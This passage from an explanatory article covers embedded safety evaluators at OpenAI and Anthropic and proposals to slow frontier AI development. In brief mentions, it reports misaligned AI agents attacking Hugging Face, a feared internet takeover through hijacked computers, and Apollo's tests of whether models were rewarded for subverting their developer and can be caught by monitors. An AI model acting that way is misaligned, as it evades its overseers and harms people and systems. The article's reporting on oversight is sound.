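Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing office rumours. It also limits the evidence that Chiodo considers most useful, because an employee may know about an undocumented problem.

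Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

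Anthropic's restriction on sharing architecture details with evaluators could also matter. The company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Evaluators would need to know early, for example, if Anthropic adopted an architecture that lets a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down.

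Six evaluators may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says such a team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Checking each for ten minutes would take six evaluators more than 12 weeks of full-time work. They could check a sample instead, but they also have to examine models.

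Apollo's pilot may provide better evidence about what embedding can achieve. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. If Apollo can settle such claims within four months, embedded evaluators will have done something that METR said a traditional pre-release test can't. The evaluators still have no power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

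### Slowing the change

The remaining proposal is to improve models more slowly so that auditors have more time. This targets the fourth premise and might also weaken the second if researchers used the time to develop better ways of looking inside models.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

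In 2023, when others called for a pause, he saw little use for the extra time because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, which left little misbehaviour to study. Current models do provide examples, and he believes that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

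At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

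Three of METR's longer reviews of Anthropic took 85, 92 and 113 days, so even a 90-day wait would have been long enough for only one of them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would have been too short for all three reviews. The proposed wait also wouldn't stop a company from selling the model in the meantime.

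Anthropic has also postponed the first training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If that kept the current model the newest in its tier for 17 weeks instead of 11, the findings of a five-week audit would be current for 71% of that time instead of 55%, and those of an 11-week audit for 35% instead of none. But most updates come from post-training, which the company can continue on its existing models. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

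Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from public release. That would give auditors more time before the public used a model, but it would not reduce the risks from models that companies use internally. It might increase those risks by lengthening internal use.

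AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary, legally required pause in improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use their computing power only to run models, not to train them. An inspector might be able to check this without understanding the models.

### The case against slowing down

The usual objection to slowing down is that other countries would not do the same. Amodei himself had argued earlier that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, his administration also strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI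 developers, but Illinois passed its act anyway.

Amodei proposes slowing AI development in the United States, tightening controls on exports of AI chips to China, and seeking a safety agreement with China. The export controls may make it harder for China to catch up, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. An agreement would also have the same verification problem as audits, with even less access.

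Other critics object to companies setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had said in June that no single lab should decide how fast AI develops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei now agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and wants binding rules. He had acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

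Some lawmakers think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has large benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, is more likely to pass a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it.

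There is little evidence so far that calls to slow down have reduced the number of models auditors must examine. Anthropic kept releasing new models after Amodei's September essay, and the delay to its next training run will affect only later models. A law based on ability thresholds would need reliable ways to measure ability. Amodei proposes no values for those thresholds in his November essay, and METR's main test can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.
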